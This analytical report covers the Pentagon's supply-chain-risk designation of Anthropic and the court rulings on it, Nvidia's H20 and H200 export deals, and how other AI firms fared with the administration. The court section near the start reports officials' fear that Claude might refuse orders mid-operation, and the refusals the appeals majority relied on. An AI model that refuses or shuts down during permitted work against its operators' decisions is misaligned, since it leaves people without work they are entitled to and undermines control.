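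These facts show that Anthropic could not switch Claude off during an attack. They do less to answer the fear that Claude itself might refuse an order, since a trained refusal needs no action by the company. On that point, Anthropic relied on the department's testing, and the government gave Lin no evidence that the tests would miss such refusals. According to Courthouse News, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the department could manage the remaining risk through ordinary decisions about which new models to buy.

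Support for Anthropic did not follow party lines. The docket lists briefs backing the company from the libertarian Cato Institute, former heads of the armed services, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan. The only brief it lists for the government before the September ruling is from Thayer. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026), they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI.

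### Why the courts disagreed

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and permanently blocked the orders. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in a 2–1 decision written by Judge Gregory Katsas.

| Point | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk the law describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | A person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
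| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | Required, because officials had shown no urgency | Unnecessary, given the urgency |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Suppose Alder Systems, the hypothetical developer, sells the army a model and states openly that it will refuse certain requests. Lin reads § 3252 as aimed at hostile actors working in secret, so this would not be a supply chain risk under that law. It could be one under the appeals court's reading of § 4713, because a refusal could endanger a mission regardless of Alder's motives.

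The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the ruling as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it deferred to the government on national security. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

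The two courts also weighed the incidents differently. The majority relied on Claude's refusals and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Lin noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation the executive had questioned.

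Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin relied heavily on officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of a "master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have made the same decision even if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if the dispute were about speech.

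Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. She thought an official who truly expected sabotage would not have written that. The appeals court found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation.

Part of the explanation may be that Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which went much further than the designation before the appeals court. The Pentagon could have excluded Anthropic over a failed contract even if the wider orders were a punishment. But Lin also found the § 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth made it on the same day and over the same dispute as the designation before the appeals court.

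Lin's procedural findings do not depend on anyone's motive. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not. The department's rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

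Lin accepted some of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also left the department free to choose another supplier.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling because she thought § 4713 also required malicious intent. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she thought that a contractor enforcing its restrictions openly and honestly did not give the government grounds to blacklist it.

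Three of the four judges took the position one would expect from the party of the president who appointed them. Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, sided with the government, and Lin, a Biden appointee, ruled against it. Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, is the exception.

Critics worry about the ruling's reach. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. Under the majority's reasoning, the answer would presumably depend on whether officials could reasonably call the refusal a danger to operations, a test that leaves officials considerable discretion.

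Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No report of a decision had appeared by early December. The case before Lin was also still on appeal in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

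For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Other agencies can use Claude, and defense contractors can use it for business unrelated to defense. The ban's scope is still partly unclear. Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

### The thaw with the White House

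Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government improved quickly after it announced Mythos on 7 April. The company limited access to about 50 partners because of the model's hacking ability. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, in talks that Lin's order describes as "productive and constructive".

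Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the department was adopting Anthropic's newest model while its leaders were defending the company's exclusion in court.

Relations improved unevenly, even within the White House, which reportedly forced Collin Burns out of the federal testing center that same month because he had worked at Anthropic. The Justice Department also kept fighting the company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the appeals court's April order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a commentary in the conservative magazine National Review, disagreed and called the designation "plain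 old bullying".

In June the Pentagon reviewed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Michael reaffirmed it in September and again in November. After the September ruling, Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, however, has said "we trust Anthropic". A company's relations with the administration can therefore differ greatly depending on which official is making the decision.

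### The export control of June 2026

Lutnick's department imposed the next restriction. On 9 June, Anthropic, in collaboration with the government, released Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and run essential services. The same day, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public as safe for general use.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic disabled them for all customers, including Americans, probably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. Commerce lifted the control on 30 June, and the company restored both models.

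The order came ten days after Trump set up voluntary testing for frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. For 18 days, Anthropic in effect needed the government's permission to offer its best models to foreigners. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece "How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war", which dates the order to 21 June, calls it "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious", but also notes that Anthropic itself had urged governments to create an authority that could block unsafe models.

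Harris and Cho do not explain why officials imposed or lifted the control. Officials may have feared the models' hacking ability, distrusted the company, or both. Without the officials' reasons, the episode is weak evidence of favoritism or hostility. It does show that officials could stop the use of a frontier model almost immediately without a new law.

### Commercial effects

The lost contract was small for Anthropic. Spread over two years, the $200 million contract was worth at most $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of the company's annual revenue, which it projected from recent sales to be $14 billion as of 12 February. By May, the figure had passed $47 billion. The dispute may even have attracted customers, since Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February.

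The reaction of other businesses was the larger threat. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the orders. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. Anthropic estimated that the orders together would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue overall.

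The company had an interest in giving the court a high estimate. But its growth in the spring does not prove the estimate wrong, because Lin had blocked most of the orders by 26 March. Trade associations told Lin that other contractors had lost contracts and faced rebuilding products that included Claude.

### Which explanation fits best

A real disagreement over military control is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. The Pentagon demanded the same clause from every AI supplier, and two appeals judges found its fear of refusals reasonable. But that fear does not explain why the Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

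Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon explains the wider orders better than its refusal of the clause does, because officials cited that criticism in their documents. The two explanations are hard to separate, however, because Anthropic refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon at the same time. In his ultimatum on 24 February, Hegseth demanded that the company accept the clause, not that it stop its criticism. A rival that refused the same clause without criticising the Pentagon publicly would provide a better test.

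Personal hostility is a poor explanation for how the dispute began. The same administration had awarded Anthropic the contract, and Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump, but his belief does not establish why officials acted. Hostility may still have made the punishment harsher, especially because Michael was both negotiating with the company and assessing the risk it posed.

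In February, Hegseth praised Claude and blacklisted Anthropic within three days, so the value of the company's products did not protect it. If officials had cared only about capability, they would have accepted the limits or waited until they had an equally good replacement. Capability explains the later improvement in relations better than it explains the blacklisting, because the White House talks came ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos. By then, Lin's injunction had also lifted the ban on civilian agencies working with Anthropic, so better relations were not the only reason they could do so again.

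## Chip exports and the other companies compared

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on excellent terms with officials, whereas Anthropic lost its military business while quarrelling with them. Huang said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned him soon after Trump returned to office, called him "a national treasure" and offered him direct access to the president, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. In sworn testimony on 1 December 2026, Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*.

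### From Biden's controls to the H20 deal

In October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, mainly to slow its military modernisation. Chip designers responded with products just below the limits, so the department tightened the rules a year later, according to the timeline in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. In January 2025 it added a worldwide licence requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The department issued all these rules under an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Hawks in both parties supported limits on sales to China.

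Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. But a month earlier, they had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with Biden's limits. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in Chinese supercomputers. Huang had attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club days before that decision, and press reports said he had won a reprieve.

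The administration reversed the decision in July, days after Huang met Trump at the White House. According to *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks*, Lutnick described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" and said the United States gained if Chinese companies kept using American technology. Officials also linked the reversal to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so Huang's meeting with Trump may not have been decisive.

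In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their China sales in exchange for licences, Fortune (2025) reported. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. Lawyers could not tell whether the payment counted as such a tax or fee without seeing its terms. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, had already opposed the H20 sales in July.

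### The H200 and the 25% share

Trump made a much bigger concession on 8 December 2025, when he cleared the H200 for sale to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, rated the chip almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Officials described the decision as a compromise between selling China Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips and selling it none, because they thought a complete ban would help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei (Pakistan Today, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025).

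Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to Huang's testimony (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he had warned the company it could not lawfully just hand over profits to the government (The New Republic, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*). The government instead collects a 25% import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for a security review on their way to China. A court might still consider the tariff a disguised export tax, but the companies best placed to sue are the ones that wanted the export licences.

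Several Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure", and Republican China hawks criticised it too. Democrats also question Nvidia's $25 million gift to Trump's White House ballroom, which the company pledged in October 2025. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money. IBTimes UK's *Trump's China Chip Deal With NVIDIA Faces Scrutiny Over $25 Million Donation* notes that nobody has publicly produced evidence that the gift was part of an exchange.

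In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned the bargain into a general rule. Officials would now judge each application for H200-class chips on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule requires that an independent laboratory test every shipment and that buyers screen their remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The total computing power an exporter sells to China under the rule may not exceed half of what it sells to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

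Nvidia also had input on the licence conditions. Early in 2026 the department showed it a draft, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a committee summary of Teter's testimony in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The department replied that its staff have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a second-hand account of a Semafor report, says Teter told officials on a call that Trump wanted them to hurry.

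### What the licence records show

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and officials approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) published the licensing records containing these figures on 19 November. The approval rate suggests that Nvidia could not get everything it wanted.

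The approvals were still generous to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the chips, or 31%, according to figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent was approved for 150,000, twice the limit per buyer that Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) had reported in May. Separate approvals for Nvidia's and AMD's chips might explain the difference.

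These totals can't show whether access to officials helped, because they combine Nvidia with AMD. Researchers would need to compare the two companies' approval rates for similar chips and buyers, and check whether approvals rose after Huang's meetings with officials.

Approval was also worth less than Nvidia had hoped. Beijing discouraged purchases to protect its own chipmakers, and no H200s had arrived by May, when Huang travelled to China with Trump to seek a breakthrough. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, as interim chief executive Colette Kress announced on 17 November. About 600,000 of the chips were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong.

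### The remote-access rule and Huang's return

Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company. American officials had been investigating it since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so.

Four days later the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data center that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. They also need one for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies thought the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-center revenue the next year, but Kress expected no effect because other customers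 were waiting for chips.

The stated aim was to stop companies from evading existing controls, which covered physical exports but not rented computing. Commerce therefore made the licence for a chip depend on who would use the data center. The House had already passed a bill sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend the controls to remote access, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

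The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, but that "Commerce has the pen" (The Straits Times, *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*). Commerce, under Secretary Lutnick, had the power to act but had not used it. A person familiar with the department's investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

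On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Trump said he had "convinced them", and according to Representative Ro Khanna's account of Huang's testimony, Vice President JD Vance had also phoned the board. Trump's help saved Huang's job, but the administration blacklisted Megaspeed within hours of the reinstatement, as CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reported, and kept the new rule, which could cost Nvidia sales.

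Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). The rise is a poor measure of what Huang's connections are worth because, unlike the companies in Fisman's Indonesian study, Nvidia regained its CEO and his connections on the same day. Trump owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, and Schumer accused him of putting his own finances first. The White House replied that outside institutions manage Trump's portfolio and that he can't direct them.

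### The investigations

Both Republicans and Democrats want to know why Commerce delayed action against Megaspeed. Singh reports in *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* that Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, said "heads should roll" and that Republicans on several committees want Lutnick to testify. Meeks promised that Democrats would get answers in 2027 if this Congress did not. He wants to hear from Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls.

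Some of the evidence may be missing. Meeks said Huang had acknowledged that an automatic setting deleted some of his messages with Trump, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Admits Deleting Messages With Donald Trump*. Mollman, working from the transcript, reports that Huang could not recall whether he had deleted any. The department's drafts and emails may therefore be more useful than Huang's phone, particularly if they show what officials planned before he spoke to Trump.

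### OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft

The other large companies wanted different things from the government, so their results are harder to compare than two licence applications would be.

| Company | What it wanted | Dated contacts | What it got or lost | Best explanation other than access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws; support for data centers; defense work | Stargate announcement, January 2025; Accord, September 2026 | Order against state laws; Pentagon deal; later an FTC investigation | Trump already opposed AI rules; OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's clause |
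| xAI and SpaceX | Government contracts; an end to some state AI laws | Musk in the White House until May 2025; Accord, September 2026 | Defense contract during Musk's break with Trump; Justice Department support in two lawsuits | SpaceX has few substitutes; officials were looking for state laws to challenge |
| Google | An end to efforts to break it up; defense work | Inauguration, January 2025; White House dinner, September 2025 | Defense contract; Justice Department kept seeking a break-up | Strong models; antitrust cases that began years earlier |
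| Meta | An end to its antitrust case; light AI rules | Inauguration, January 2025; reported call to Trump, May 2026 | FTC took it to trial, where Meta won; shorter federal review of models | A judge decided the case; Trump disliked burdens on developers |
| Microsoft | Permission to install advanced chips in the Gulf | White House dinner, September 2025; Accord lunch, September 2026 | Diffusion Rule dropped; licences for the United Arab Emirates | It had won similar licences under Biden |

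OpenAI's best-known early success is Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, with Sam Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son. The money was private, and construction at the first site, in Texas, had begun under Biden, so the event is better evidence of good relations than of a government favor. Trump backed the project even though Elon Musk, then one of his closest advisers and a rival of Altman's, said publicly that the partners did not have the money.

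The Pentagon deals of early 2026 are a closer comparison. Musk's xAI accepted the demand for "all lawful uses" on classified systems shortly before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement on the night of the exclusion. It accepted the same demand but said the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its safety systems and run the models only in the cloud. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened its wording on surveillance.

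OpenAI had tied its limits to existing law, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses. That difference could justify giving the work to OpenAI, but it is a weaker justification for blacklisting Anthropic, because a model with OpenAI's safeguards might also refuse a request during an operation. OpenAI also had better relations with the White House, and its president was a major Trump donor. The comparison suggests unequal treatment but doesn't show whether the contract terms or the relationship caused it.

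### Separating access from size and capability

Companies with good access usually do well, but this would be true even if access had no effect. Suppose there are ten large AI companies, eight of which have access, and ten small ones, two of which do. Officials ignore access and approve 80% of requests from large companies and 20% from small ones. Companies with access would still succeed 68% of the time (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 out of 10), against 32% for those without it. We can learn much about the effect of access only from cases where a highly capable company lacks it or a less capable one has it.

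Some companies with access to the administration still failed to get what they wanted from it. Nvidia could not prevent the H20 restriction in April 2025, although Lutnick had already promised Huang that the administration would listen to him. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied Trump to settle the FTC's case against Meta, but the agency took the company to trial that same month. Google's Sundar Pichai attended the inauguration, but the Justice Department kept asking a judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which the judge refused to do in September 2025. Meta and Google both got relief in their antitrust cases from the courts, where access to the president should not matter.

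xAI is the best example of a company winning without good relations. On 5 June 2025 Musk and Trump fell out publicly over the president's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. In July the Pentagon still gave xAI an AI contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Press reports that month said officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Musk returned to the White House for a dinner in November. The government's need for SpaceX's rockets explains xAI's safety better than its need for xAI's models, since the Pentagon had three other AI suppliers.

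Intel's relations with Trump improved within about two weeks, while its products stayed the same. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. They met four days later, and by 22 August Trump was praising Tan and announcing that the government would take a stake of about 10% in Intel. The improvement evidently owed more to the meeting or the shares than to Intel's products.

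AMD's treatment complicates the argument that chip export policy favored Nvidia. Huang did the recorded bargaining over the H200, but the January rule also covered AMD's comparable chip, and AMD, like Nvidia, had accepted the 15% terms in August. Huang's access seems to have helped the industry change a policy without giving Nvidia an exemption that its closest American competitor could not use. Customers and smaller developers may have benefited less, but they were not applying for the same licences.

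Nvidia's losses in November 2026 are harder to interpret. Its chips were as capable after the scandal as before, so capability can't explain why the rule came that week. Publicity is as plausible a cause as damaged relations, since in Culpepper's theory companies lose influence once voters pay attention. Bessent's deputy had also been pressing for action against Megaspeed for months, so officials may have been preparing the rule before Huang resigned.

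### Company-specific decisions under Biden

Biden's officials made decisions about individual companies too. In August 2022 they told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China, about six weeks before publishing the general rule. In 2024 the Commerce Department helped shape Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and made removing Chinese equipment part of the deal. It also awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising American chip factories.

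Musk's companies also had complaints in those years. The Federal Communications Commission, under a Democratic majority, denied SpaceX about $885 million in rural internet subsidies for Starlink, saying the company had not shown that the service could meet the program's requirements. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, dissented and accused the agency of joining a campaign against Musk. As in the disagreement over Anthropic, officials said they were acting on performance, and critics saw the action as punishment.

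Even taking a share of a company's earnings had a precedent. Biden's Commerce Department required companies that received more than $150 million in chip subsidies to return part of any profits well above their forecasts. The government was recovering public money under published terms. But in the H20 and H200 deals, it gave the companies no subsidy and charged them for permission to make sales it had restricted on national security grounds.

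The president's role has changed more. Under Biden, agencies issued chip controls as general rules, and the administration adopted the Diffusion Rule despite Nvidia's public opposition. Trump personally negotiated the price of the H200 licences with Nvidia's chief executive, and his officials wrote the general rule afterwards.
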